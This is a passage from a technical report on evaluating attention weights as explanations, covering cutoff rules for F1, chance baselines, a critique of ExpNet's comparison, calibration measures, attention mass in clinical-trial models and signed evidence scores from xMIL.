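A fixed threshold is the simplest rule and, for softmax weights, usually the worst. Because the weights sum to 1, at most 1/t words can have a weight of t or more, so a threshold of 0.10 can never select more than ten words, however long the text is. ERASER's film reviews average 774 tokens. If 7.45% of them are important, as in the ordinary validation set, that is about 58 tokens, and F1 could not exceed 0.29 even with a perfect ranking. Kamp and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier study that used a threshold of 0.1 for other kinds of importance score, since scores tend to be smaller in longer sentences.

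Comparing each weight with the mean, which is 1/n for n words, adjusts for length, but the result can depend on whether words exactly at the mean are selected. "Slow" has a weight of exactly 1/n in the review, so selecting words *above* the mean gives an F1 of 0.667, while selecting words *at or above* it gives 0.857. With uniform attention, the first version selects nothing and the second selects everything. The rule also becomes stricter when a separator absorbs much of the attention. In a 200-word review where the separator has a weight of 0.60, a word needs about two and a half times the average word's weight to be selected.

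A stricter rule sets the threshold at one standard deviation above the mean. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) used it in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* to select the words in earlier sentences that had influenced a translation. For texts without annotations, they raised the threshold to two standard deviations above the mean to keep only the most salient words. As the table shows, the standard deviation depends on how sharp the weights are.

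Top-k selection avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Evaluators choose k in several ways. Kamp and colleagues found earlier studies that set k to 1 and 2, and one that set it to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) describes another that used 10% of each input's length, assuming that longer inputs have more important words. A common choice is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. DeYoung and colleagues used that rule to decide how many words to remove when testing a model's behaviour. To measure how well continuous scores agree with rationales, they used the area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no k.

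A fixed k set to the average rationale length doesn't suit every example, because rationales vary in length. If k words are selected and m are important, F1 cannot exceed 2 × min(k, m)/(k + m). Kamp and colleagues report that annotators highlighted an average of 4 tokens per sentence pair in the e-SNLI dataset, with a standard deviation of 3. With k = 4, even a perfect ranking gets an F1 of only 0.40 on a pair with one highlighted token and 0.73 on a pair with seven. Reporting this maximum next to the F1 keeps readers from mistaking the effect of a fixed k for a failure of attention.

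Ties need a rule too. *Learning to Explain*, the ExpNet paper, breaks them in favour of earlier words. With uniform attention, that rule would select "the acting is" from our review and score 0, while favouring later words would select "thin and slow" and score 0.667.

Kamp and colleagues propose letting k vary with the input by selecting the peaks in the scores, which are the words that score higher than both neighbours and higher than the mean. In the review these are "acting", "superb" and "thin". They tested the rule on e-SNLI with six importance scores, based on gradients or on changes to the input rather than on attention. Compared with a fixed k of 4, it mainly raised agreement for two gradient-based scores that had agreed least with the others. For one of them, the gain was 0.10 over a fixed k of 1 and 0.01 over a k of 5, and there was no gain over a larger k. So part of the disagreement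 between the methods came from the choice of k.

Selecting only peaks is a disadvantage when the reference consists of phrases. Two neighbouring words cannot both be peaks, so every selected span is one word long. Such a span can match a one-word rationale but not a longer one under ERASER's span F1, because it covers at most half of the longer rationale and a match requires more than half. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated words may not capture how people group words into phrases. On the other hand, the 2024 paper on syntactic spans warns that using the mean alone would select groups of redundant neighbours, which inflates both k and agreement.

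If labelled data are available, an evaluator can try many cuts on one set of inputs, keep the one with the best F1 and apply it to another set. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that scores which order cases by their true probability of being positive can reach the best possible F1, given the right cut. The gain from tuning the cut can be large. On an artificial dataset with few positives, *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports a best F1 of 58.0% with the classifiers' default cuts. Tuning the cuts raised two of the classifiers to 67.5%, the highest F1 possible on those data. A logistic regression reached only 56.5% because it could not fit the shape of the data and so ordered the cases wrongly, which changing the cut does not fix.

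The proof assumes a single order over all the words that share a cut, but the softmax normalises attention weights separately for each input. Suppose a five-word review has two important words with weights of 0.40 and 0.30, and three others with 0.10 each. A fifty-word review has five important words at 0.06 and the rest at about 0.016. Attention ranks the words perfectly within each review, but no single cut works for both, because any cut low enough to select the important words of the long review also selects every word of the short one. Multiplying each weight by the number of words in its input before tuning the cut solves the problem in this example, but it won't always.

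Tuning the cut on the test data inflates the result. If we rank the ten words of the review at random and pick the best cut for that ranking, the expected F1 is 0.58, compared with 0.30 for selecting three words at random. A single cut shared by thousands of words inflates the result much less, but the inflation grows with every other choice the evaluator makes on the same data. Sarti and colleagues included the attention head that agreed best with each dataset's annotations, and they call its result a best-case estimate.

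### What chance would give

Let a share p of the n words be important, and select a share q of them at random. On average, pqn of the selected words are important. The words selected and the important words add up to qn + pn, so the expected F1 is

2pq/(p + q).

This is exact if the number of selected words is fixed, and approximate if each word is selected independently at random. If the random selection is as large as the reference, q equals p, and the expected F1 is also p. Sarti and colleagues used a random baseline of this kind.

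The formula rises with q, however. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that anyone whose scores contain no information maximises the expected F1 by selecting everything. The result is 2p/(1 + p):

| Prevalence | Random selection as large as the reference | Everything selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
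| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

*The Dutch Draw* (2022) turns this into a general baseline. It considers random selections of every size and uses the best of them, which for F1 is the whole input.

When we cut the review at 0.15, we select two words and get an F1 of 0.40. Two random words would average 0.24, so the attention weights seem to contain some information, as far as one short review can show. But highlighting the entire review would score 0.46, even though no reader would want that highlight. This is a weakness of F1 more than of the two words, and a good reason to report precision and the number of selected words alongside F1.

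Kitada and Iyatomi's best token F1 was 0.128. Selecting every word would have given an F1 between 0.14 and 0.32 if the marked share of their test reviews lay between the 7.45% of ERASER's ordinary annotations and the 19.10% of its exhaustive ones. The same weights had an AUROC of 0.651, so the ranking was better than chance, and a looser cut might have scored a higher F1. The word-selecting model in ERASER scored 0.322, about what selecting every word would give with 19.10% of the words marked.

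Tuning the cut makes this worse when the scores are weak. Lipton and colleagues found that with the optimal cut for F1, a classifier often predicted rare labels it had no useful information about, which they consider undesirable. Similarly, a cut tuned on nearly uninformative attention will tend to highlight the whole text.

### ExpNet and its thirteen rivals

This matters for *Learning to Explain*, which reports some of the most striking F1 results for any attention-based method. For each token, its method, ExpNet, takes two weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer: the attention from the classification token to that token, and the attention in the other direction. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units and 417 parameters in total turns these 24 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. BERT itself does not change. ExpNet learns from rationales for two tasks and then scores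 the words of a third.

ExpNet had the highest F1 on all three tasks, with 0.398 on SST-2, 0.468 on CoLA and 0.473 on HateXplain. The highest scores among the thirteen other methods were 0.350, 0.356 and 0.396. By AUROC, ExpNet was best only on SST-2, and some gradient-based methods were slightly ahead on the other two. The paper suggests that ExpNet is good at choosing the right set of words because its training objective rewards that, while some other methods are better at ordering them.

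ExpNet selects every word that scores above 0.5, or the single best word if none does. For the other methods, the paper selects the k highest-scoring words, with k = 3 for SST-2, 15 for CoLA and 9 for HateXplain. The comparison therefore tests each ranking together with its cutting rule.

The rule leaves almost nothing to compare on CoLA, because its sentences, which are examples from linguistics publications, are short. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), who introduced the dataset in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, print ten randomly chosen sentences, which have 3 to 14 words. With k = 15, a method would select every word in all ten. *Learning to Explain* states that its method selects every word when a sentence has fewer than k words.

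The detailed results confirm that this happened on a large scale. Raw attention has a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.214 on CoLA. A method that selects every word has a precision equal to the prevalence, and a prevalence of 0.214 gives an F1 of 0.353, which is what the paper reports for raw attention. Most of the other methods are within 0.02 of this value. SHAP and LIME, which estimate importance by changing the input, score a little lower (0.330 and 0.323), probably because the procedure drops words with negative scores. We can learn very little from these numbers about how well any of the thirteen methods ranks the words.

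The paper describes k as the average number of important words in the training data, but 15 is too high for these sentences. About 21% of the words are marked, so an average rationale of 15 words would require sentences of about 70 words. In sentences as long as the ten printed examples, the average rationale would have about two words.

The random baseline's F1 on CoLA also looks wrong. This baseline marks each word with a fixed probability, and its reported F1 is 0.387, while the established methods score between 0.323 and 0.356. By Lipton and colleagues' formula, no random selection can have an expected F1 above 0.353 at this prevalence. The baseline was run only once, but the 161 test sentences contain too many words for luck to be a plausible explanation.

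The random baseline's values for CoLA and HateXplain may have been swapped. Its row in the detailed results is out of order, and its numbers are consistent only if the F1 of 0.387 belongs with a precision of 0.388. A random selection's precision should be close to the prevalence, which is far lower on CoLA. If 0.387 belongs to HateXplain, random marking has a higher F1 there than raw attention, which has 0.362, and the earlier estimate that raw attention gets a fifth of the way from random marking to a second annotator is wrong. Raw attention would still contain information, because its precision is 0.541, compared with 0.388 for random marking. Its F1 would be lower mainly because it selected only half as many words.

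We can recover the size of each selection from the published figures, because recall divided by precision is the number of selected words per marked word:

| Task | ExpNet: F1 | ExpNet: selected per marked word | Best other method: F1 | Best other method: selected per marked word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.398 | 2.3 | 0.350 (GAE) | 0.8 |
| CoLA | 0.468 | 2.0 | 0.356 (GradCAM) | 4.6 |
| HateXplain | 0.473 | 1.0 | 0.396 (GradCAM) | 0.6 |

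GAE combines attention weights with gradients, and GradCAM uses gradients at the last layer. On SST-2, ExpNet selected almost three times as many words as GAE. Its recall was higher (0.660 against 0.316), but its precision was lower (0.285 against 0.391). If GAE continued down its ranking until it had selected as many words as ExpNet, about 23% of the additional words would have to be marked for it to match ExpNet's F1. That is not demanding, since roughly a fifth to a quarter of all words in the test sentences appear to be marked.

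For the same reason, ExpNet's F1 of 0.398 on SST-2 may be no better than that of selecting every word. The random baseline's precision suggests that 26% of words are marked, in which case selecting every word would score 0.41. Raw attention's results give a lower estimate. It selected three words per sentence, or 0.81 for every marked word, which implies 3.7 marked words per sentence. Kitada and Iyatomi give an average sentence length of 18 words for SST, the source of SST-2, so about 21% of words would be marked and selecting every word would score 0.34.

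HateXplain is the strongest case for ExpNet, because ExpNet selected about as many words there as the annotators marked, with a precision of 0.466 and a recall of 0.478. GradCAM selected fewer words and had a higher precision, 0.521. If it had selected as many words as the annotators marked, it would have matched ExpNet if about 40% of the additional words were marked. That is plausible if GradCAM is one of the gradient-based methods with a slightly higher AUROC than ExpNet, but confirming it would take a new evaluation.

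On CoLA, ExpNet found 71% of the marked words while selecting far fewer words than the other methods, so it is probably better than highlighting the whole sentence. The margin of error is wide (0.468 ± 0.079). It is unknown whether ExpNet is better than GradCAM with two highlighted words per sentence.

The same effect may influence the paper's own comparison of ExpNet's inputs. On HateXplain, a version that used only the weights from each token to the classification token had an F1 of 0.503, and one that used only the opposite direction had 0.484. Both beat the full network's 0.473. Some of the gain could come from better information, and some from the 0.5 cut selecting a different number of words in each version. On CoLA, the full network was clearly ahead, with 0.468 against 0.384 and 0.391 for the single-direction versions.

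A fairer test would use the same rule to cut the scores of all fourteen methods. It could select the top k words for ExpNet too, with k close to the length of the rationales, and repeat the comparison for several values of k. Or it could tune a cutoff for each method on the two tasks that ExpNet learns from and apply it to the third. This would also show how well a cutoff transfers between tasks, which users need to know when they have no rationales for a new task.

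## Calibration: can a weight be read as a probability or a share?

If attention weights were probabilities of importance, a weight of 0.30 would mean the same thing in every review and for every model, and a cutoff would be much easier to reuse across tasks. Ranking metrics cannot test whether the weights are probabilities, because these metrics depend only on the order of the weights.

### Measuring calibration

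Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that among all elements with a score of p, a share p is important:

P(important | score = p) = p.

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace calibration back to weather forecasting and reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. It rained after 7 of the 31 forecasts that gave a probability of 20–29%, or 23% of the time. It rained after 8 of the 15 that gave 40–49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were a little too low.

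One case cannot show whether a score is calibrated. "Superb" either is important or isn't, so a weight of 0.30 is off by 0.70 or by 0.30. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, makes this point and notes that only scores of 0 and 1 can be exactly right for a single case. An evaluator therefore has to pool elements from many inputs. Suppose we pool 100 reviews of ten words each and group the 1,000 words by attention weight (the numbers are invented):

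| Weight | Words | Mean weight | Share important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 500 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 300 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 150 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 and above | 50 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the last column against the mean weight. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. All four points here lie above it, because the fraction of important words in every group is higher than the mean weight.

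The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of words in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.26 + 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.34, or 0.20. Grouping the words approximates the strict definition, which *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) gives as the expected value of |P(important | score) − score|.

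The choice of groups can change the result a lot. If we group the weights in the example review into ranges of width 0.1, the weights of "slow", "acting" and "superb" fall exactly on boundaries. Putting them in the upper range gives an error of 0.29, and the lower range gives 0.20. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) criticises reliability diagrams for this kind of instability and proposes an algorithm that chooses the groups from the data.

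Dividing attention weights into ranges of equal width works especially badly for long texts. Because the weights sum to 1, at least 764 tokens in a 774-token film review would fall in the lowest of ten ranges. Dividing the tokens into groups of equal size shows more detail.

Zero calibration error is also easy to achieve with scores that don't distinguish between words. If 30% of all words are important, giving every word a score of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated but useless as an explanation.

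The *Brier score* catches this. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the label, where the label is 1 for important elements and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. For the example review, in which "superb", "thin" and "slow" are important:

| Scores | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.209 | 0.905 |
| 0.30 for every word | 0.210 | 0.500 |
| Attention weights times 3 | 0.132 | 0.905 |

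The raw weights rank the words well, but their Brier score is hardly better than that of a constant prediction. Multiplying the weights by 3 improves the score by more than a third without changing the ranking.

But the Brier score measures more than calibration. *Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (2019) states that a smaller Brier score means a better calibrated model, which isn't always true. Scores of 0.80 for every important word and 0.20 for every other word are badly calibrated, since the observed shares of important words are 1 and 0. Yet their Brier score is 0.04, which is better than the 0.21 of the perfectly calibrated constant.

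*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* explains that scores of this type are the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, which depends on how well the predicted scores separate the cases. If all words in a row of the first table had the same weight, the calibration term would be 0.054 and the refinement term 0.162, for a total of 0.216. Better calibration could remove only the calibration term.

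### Why weights that sum to 1 are not probabilities of importance

Multiplying by 3 helped because the review has three important words but its weights sum to 1. The same mismatch affects almost every use of softmax attention.

If scores are calibrated, the expected number of important elements in a pool equals the sum of their scores. Softmax weights add up to 1 per input, so the weights in 100 reviews add up to 100. However good the attention is, its weights can therefore be calibrated only if those reviews contain 100 important words, an average of one per review.

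The argument also gives a lower limit for the calibration error. The average gap cannot be smaller than the difference between the prevalence and the mean weight. For inputs with n elements, m of them important, this difference is

|m − 1|/n.

For the pooled reviews it is 2/10, or 0.20, which equals the calibration error found above. All of that error would remain even if the attention were perfect.

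The bags that Haab and colleagues use are a more extreme case. Each has 250 instances, about half of them important, so the mean weight is 0.004 while the prevalence is 0.5. If ideal attention spread its weight equally over the 125 important instances, each would get 0.008 and the others would get 0. The AUROC would be 1, but the Brier score would be 0.492, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for giving every instance a score of 0.5. Haab and colleagues write that nobody should expect attention weights to be well calibrated, which is why they chose AUROC and warn against careless use of accuracy and F1.

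A low calibration error can be misleading. If 10 of the 1,000 patches on a slide are important, uniform attention gives each patch a score of 0.001. The calibration error is only 0.009, but the scores are ten times too low and do not rank the patches. When important elements are rare, reporting the mean score next to the prevalence helps, because the error can be large as a ratio even when the difference is small.

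A sum of 1 is correct when every input has exactly one important element. In translation, for example, a weight can be the probability that a particular source word is the one being translated, which is how Bahdanau and colleagues defined it. Such weights could be calibrated, but this has to be tested, since a model can give words a weight of 0.95 and be right about only 70% of them. The interpretation fails for inputs with no important element, such as negative bags, because their weights also sum to 1.

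A model can avoid the constraint that weights sum to 1 by applying a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, to each word's score separately. Three words can then all score 0.90. Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, trained attention this way but still rescaled the values to sum to 1 before averaging the word vectors. An evaluator testing calibration in such a model should save the values before they are rescaled.

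### Recalibrating on labelled data

Recalibration turns existing scores into better probabilities with a function learned from labelled examples. *Platt scaling* uses a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

q = σ(a · s + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Here s is the original score and q is the recalibrated one. Silva Filho and colleagues note that this form follows if the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same variance. Attention weights rarely fit this assumption because most of them are close to zero, so their logarithms are usually a better input. For the pooled reviews, using log weights with a = 1.35 and b = 2.65 turns the four mean weights into 0.11, 0.35, 0.62 and 0.87, close to the observed shares of 0.12, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90.

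Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of importance never falls as the score rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. This makes it more flexible than Platt scaling, but *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) found that isotonic regression produced jagged reliability curves that crossed the diagonal many times. The same paper also found that Platt scaling's curves typically kept some features of the original miscalibration.

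Fitting isotonic regression to the ten words of our review shows how easily it overfits. The six lowest words get 0, "slow", "thin" and "acting" all get 0.67, and "superb" gets 1. The Brier score falls to 0.067. The AUROC also rises, from 0.905 to 0.952, because "acting" now ties with "thin" and "slow" instead of outranking them. These gains would not carry over to a new review. Platt scaling never changes the ranking when *a* is positive, so it cannot inflate the AUROC in this way.

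Recalibration therefore needs a fairly large set of labelled inputs that the evaluator doesn't use for the final test. The top group in the pooled reviews has only 50 words, so its observed share of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04. The real uncertainty may be larger, because words from one review share a softmax and often a topic. Lane describes bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data. For attention, resampling whole reviews is safer than resampling single words.

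The labels also determine what the recalibrated probability means. If the labels are human rationales, 0.90 means a 90% chance that an annotator would mark the word, so it still measures plausibility. That chance depends on the instructions annotators receive. ERASER's exhaustive annotators marked more than twice as much of the film reviews as its ordinary annotators, so probabilities fitted to the ordinary annotations would be much too low for the exhaustive ones.

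A Platt function fitted at one input length can fail at another. Suppose the same model is applied to reviews of 100 words with the same share of important words, and every weight is a tenth of what it was. The Platt function from above gives the top group a probability of 0.22, although 90% of its words are important. Over all words, it predicts a prevalence of 0.03, when the true value is 0.30. Multiplying each weight by the number of words in the review, as with a shared cutoff, would fix this example. It would not fix the problem if longer reviews contained a smaller share of important words, as they may well do.

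When only the prevalence changes, a standard correction multiplies the odds of importance by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones. A probability of 0.50 at a prevalence of 0.30 becomes 0.11 at a prevalence of 0.05. The correction assumes that the score distributions for important and unimportant words each stay the same. Softmax weights violate this assumption when the length of the input or the competition within it changes. In the earlier example, adding a second word as strong as "superb" lowered its weight from 0.30 to 0.23, so any fixed increasing function of the weight would give "superb" a lower probability of importance.

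Silva Filho and colleagues limit their survey to classifiers used in the setting where they were calibrated, allowing only for changes in prevalence or in how much each kind of error matters. The same limit is sensible for attention, so someone who moves from film reviews to clinical reports should expect to need new labels.

### Where to cut calibrated scores

Calibrated scores solve the practical problem of choosing a cutoff for F1. Lipton and colleagues prove that the best cutoff for calibrated probabilities is half the best attainable F1.

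Suppose a selection has an F1 of F, and we consider adding a word that is important with probability p. Adding it increases the expected numerator of F1 by 2p and the denominator by 1. The fraction rises only if 2p is larger than F, so the word is worth adding if p exceeds F/2.

We can check this with the pooled reviews, which have 300 important words. Using the observed shares as calibrated probabilities:

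| Groups selected | Words selected | Important words selected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest group | 50 | 45 | 0.26 |
| Highest two | 200 | 135 | 0.54 |
| Highest three | 500 | 240 | 0.60 |
| All four | 1,000 | 300 | 0.46 |

The best F1 is 0.60, so the rule puts the cutoff at a probability of 0.30. This correctly selects the third group, whose share is 0.35, and leaves out the fourth, whose share is 0.12. Applying the same cutoff to the raw weights would select only the highest group, for an F1 of 0.26. The right cutoff for the raw weights is 0.05.

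On Haab and colleagues' bags, the rule would select nothing from the ideal attention, even though its ranking is perfect. The best F1 there is 1, so the rule gives a cutoff of 0.5, but no instance has a weight above 0.008. *Optimizing F-measure* proves that a good cutoff still exists when scores are in the right order, but finding it takes labelled data.

Even with calibrated scores, the cutoff depends on the other elements in the evaluation. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a probability of 0.10, which the rule selects if that is the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.50, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the cutoff is half of that, about 1/3, so the same case is not selected. A word in one review could therefore gain or lose its highlight because of the text in another. For an explanation that people will read,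 a fixed probability cutoff is easier to justify. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the F1 cutoff never exceeds 0.5, so the rule often selects words that are more likely unimportant than important.

### Attention mass

The weights can also be read literally as shares of what mattered. This reading suits weights that sum to 1 better than the probability reading does. The usual measure is *attention mass*, the sum of the weights on important elements. In the review, it is 0.30 + 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.54.

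Uniform attention has an attention mass equal to the prevalence, and so does randomly shuffled attention on average. The 0.54 is therefore 1.8 times the chance level of 0.30. If important elements get r times the average weight of unimportant ones, and p is the prevalence, the attention mass is

rp/(rp + 1 − p).

The important words in the review have an average weight of 0.18 and the others 0.066, so their ratio r is 2.7. This formula is useful for long texts, where p can be so small that even strongly selective attention gives the important words a low mass.

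Attention mass depends on how sharp the weights are. Doubling the logits raises it from 0.54 to 0.69, and dividing them by 100 lowers it to 0.30, although neither change affects the ranking. It is also sensitive to attention sinks, as the separator example showed. It doesn't reward finding all the important words, because a model that puts all its weight on "superb" gets a perfect score of 1 while ignoring "thin" and "slow".

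A high mass doesn't confirm the individual shares either. Weights of 0.18 on each of the three marked words would also add up to 0.54. Highlights record only which words matter, so testing whether "superb" should get 0.30 and "slow" 0.10 requires a reference with an amount for every word, such as each word's measured effect on the model.

### Low attention mass in clinical-trial reports

Lehman and colleagues gave an early example of how far attention mass and AUROC can differ. They asked models whether a trial had found that a treatment, compared with an alternative, significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference. The models had to answer from the full report, which averages about 4,200 tokens. Medical doctors wrote 10,137 such questions for 2,419 articles and marked the passages that supported the answers.

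The main models read the report with a recurrent network and averaged its word vectors with attention. In some versions the attention depended on the question, and in some Lehman and colleagues first trained it on the marked passages. Test results, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Model | AUROC for marked tokens | Attention mass | F1 on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.759 | 0.047 | 0.508 |
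| Attention, pretrained on passages | 0.880 | 0.129 | 0.505 |
| Question-dependent attention | 0.706 | 0.059 | 0.505 |
| Question-dependent, pretrained | 0.836 | 0.125 | 0.520 |

An AUROC of 0.880 suggests that attention ranks the evidence above other text quite well, but about 87% of the weight still falls outside the evidence. Lehman and colleagues also report that even pretrained models put less than 14% of their attention on evidence in the validation data, though one variant in their appendix reached 17%. They conclude that the models are "simply not learning to attend well".

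That conclusion seems to describe the weights too harshly. ERASER's clinical-trial dataset builds on this corpus, and its ordinary annotations cover 1.38% of the text. If the share is similar here, uniform attention would have a mass of about 0.014. One of Lehman and colleagues' baselines supports this estimate, as its nearly random ranking (AUROC 0.523) had a mass of 0.012. The pretrained model's 0.129 is then about nine times chance. By the formula above, it gave a marked token about 11 times the weight of an unmarked one, but there are about 71 unmarked tokens for every marked one, so a mass of 0.50 would require a ratio of about 71.

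Some of the missing mass may also have been on good evidence. ERASER's exhaustive annotators marked more than three times as much of the clinical-trial reports as its ordinary annotators did. Because the network processed the report from left to right, its vector just after a passage could also contain information from that passage, and attention on that vector would count as a miss.

Lehman and colleagues have better evidence that the models used the reports poorly. A neural network given only the marked passages reached an F1 of 0.739, against 0.520 for the best model that had to find them itself. This shows that locating the evidence was the main difficulty, but attention mass was a poor guide to which model located it best. On the validation data, the variant with the highest mass, 0.171, had an F1 of 0.482, while another with a mass of only 0.044 had an F1 of 0.508, close to the best.

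The AUROC was also unstable, peaking while the models were training on the marked passages and falling sharply once they switched to the actual task. A model that has learned to attend to human evidence may stop doing so when training no longer rewards it.

### "Calibrated attention" with a different meaning

In recent work on language models, "attention calibration" usually means removing some unwanted influence from the attention weights rather than matching them to frequencies. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025), for instance, retrains only a language model's attention to counter attention sinks and overly diffuse weights, though researchers more often subtract a baseline.

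Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, studied models that answer a question from 10 or 20 retrieved documents. The models gave more attention to documents near the beginning and end of the prompt, whatever those documents contained. Hsieh and colleagues treat attention as a sum of two parts, the document's relevance and a bias that depends only on its position. To estimate the bias, they put a dummy document in the same position and measure the attention it gets. Subtracting this leaves what they call calibrated attention. With invented numbers for three documents, of which only the middle one is relevant:

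| Position | Attention | Attention to a dummy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Middle (relevant) | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Last | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The subtraction moves the relevant document from last place to first and raises the AUROC from 0 to 1. Platt scaling cannot do this, because it applies the same increasing function to every score. Subtracting a baseline takes a different amount from each element, so it produces a new ranking that needs its own evaluation.

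The gains from subtraction can be large. When the relevant document was in the middle, it was among the three with the most attention in 36% of cases with 10 documents and 21% with 20, compared with 30% and 15% for a random order. After subtraction, it was among the top three in 74% and 68% of cases. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the additive model is only an approximation. If it held exactly, whichever of two documents got more attention when placed in one position would also get more in any other position. This was true for 72% of the pairs they tested.

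Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, use a similar idea to rank search results. They put the documents and the search query in one prompt and add up the attention from the query's tokens to each document. Then they replace the query with "N/A", repeat the calculation and subtract the second total from the first. The second total captures attention to early and late positions, titles and punctuation. Without the subtraction, their average nDCG@10 on two search tasks fell from 57.1 to 50.0. This metric rewards relevant documents among the first ten results, especially near the top. *ReAttn* (2026) uses the same subtraction and describes the final score as the change in attention when the real query replaces the empty one.

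Such a score cannot be a probability or a share, because it is negative for every document that loses attention when the real query appears. If all the attention went to the documents in both runs, the differences would add up to zero.

Subtraction also helps only if the baseline contains no information about relevance. Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026), in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, tested this with prompts that contain instructions as well as a query. On plain queries about scientific claims, subtraction raised the nDCG@10 of the model Gemma-3-4B from 0.580 to 0.649 and made the ranking less dependent on the order of the documents. With instructions, the same model's results were mixed:

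| Instructions | No subtraction | Baseline with instruction | Baseline without instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, same for all queries (ExcluIR) | 0.725 | 0.816 | 0.784 |
| Specific to each query (FollowIR) | 0.411 | 0.352 | 0.427 |
| Long description of the user and their needs (InstructIR) | 0.578 | 0.275 | 0.825 |

In the last row, replacing the query with "N/A" left a detailed description of what the user wanted, so the model still attended to the right documents, and the subtraction removed that signal. Karypis and colleagues confirmed this by ranking documents only by what the instruction added to the baseline. In three models, this ranking scored an nDCG@10 of 0.62 to 0.78 on InstructIR, compared with about 0.05 for a baseline without the instruction.

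Anyone who subtracts a baseline from attention weights can run the same check by putting the elements in random order and scoring the baseline alone against the reference. If the baseline's AUROC is well above 0.5, subtracting it will probably remove some of the signal the evaluation is meant to measure.

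## Evidence for and against a prediction

Suppose the model labels the example review "negative". "Thin" and "slow" support that label, while "superb" opposes it. The annotator marked all three as important, so the average precision of 0.806 does not distinguish supporting words from opposing ones. The heat map doesn't either. Its darkest word, "superb", is the strongest evidence against the prediction, but a reader could easily take it for the main reason.

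Attention weights cannot distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it, because they are never negative. In the basic form of attention they are also the same for every label, so the map would look identical if we asked why the review might be "positive". Early and colleagues distinguish between identifying which elements matter and identifying what outcome each one supports, and point out that attention does only the first.

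### Scoring both sides

To test whether attention separates the two kinds of evidence, we can look for the supporting words at the top of the ranking and the opposing words at the bottom:

| Words to find | Order of the list | Ranks | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| thin, slow (supporting) | Largest weight first | 3 and 4 | 0.417 |
| superb (opposing) | Smallest weight first | 10 | 0.100 |
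| Mean of both | | | 0.258 |

Random scores would average 0.33 on this test, so the weights do worse than chance here even though they rank the important words well. Reversing the weights puts "and" and "is" first, but these words have small weights because they hardly matter, not because they count against the label.

Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, introduced this metric for models that classify bags of instances. They replace the usual instance labels with evidence scores, which are positive for an instance that supports a given class, negative for one that opposes it and zero for an irrelevant one. The score of an instance may depend on what else is in the bag. If s is the explanation being tested, the metric is

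½ · [AUPRC(supporting instances, s) + AUPRC(opposing instances, −s)].

It equals 1 if all supporting instances rank first and all opposing instances rank last. Hense and colleagues call it AUPRC-2, and we call it the two-sided score.

They compute it for every class, not only the predicted one, and average the results. For the label "positive", "superb" becomes the supporting word and the other two become opposing words. The same attention weights score 1 for the supporting side and 0.196 for the opposing side, an average of 0.598. The mean over both labels is 0.428. No single ranking of the ten words could raise that mean above 0.564, because a ranking that scores well for one label scores badly for the other.

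A signed score can do much better without any change to the model. In the linear classifier from the start of the report, each word contributes its attention weight times cᵢ to the score for "positive". We gave "superb" a cᵢ of 0.5 and "slow" a cᵢ of −2. If "thin" has a cᵢ of −1 and the other words have 0, the contributions to "negative" are 0.20 for "slow", 0.14 for "thin" and −0.15 for "superb". With these signed contributions, the two-sided score is 1 for both labels.

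The two-sided score still depends only on the order of the contributions, so it doesn't measure whether zero is in the right place. Adding 10 to every contribution would leave the score at 1, even though every word would then appear to support the prediction.

### The xMIL experiments

Real data rarely come with labels for opposing evidence, so Hense and colleagues built bags of 30 images of handwritten digits. They used three tasks:

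- **4-Bags**, which Early and colleagues had proposed. Only 8s and 9s matter. Bags with an 8 but no 9 are class 1, those with a 9 but no 8 are class 2, those with both digits are class 3, and all others are class 0.
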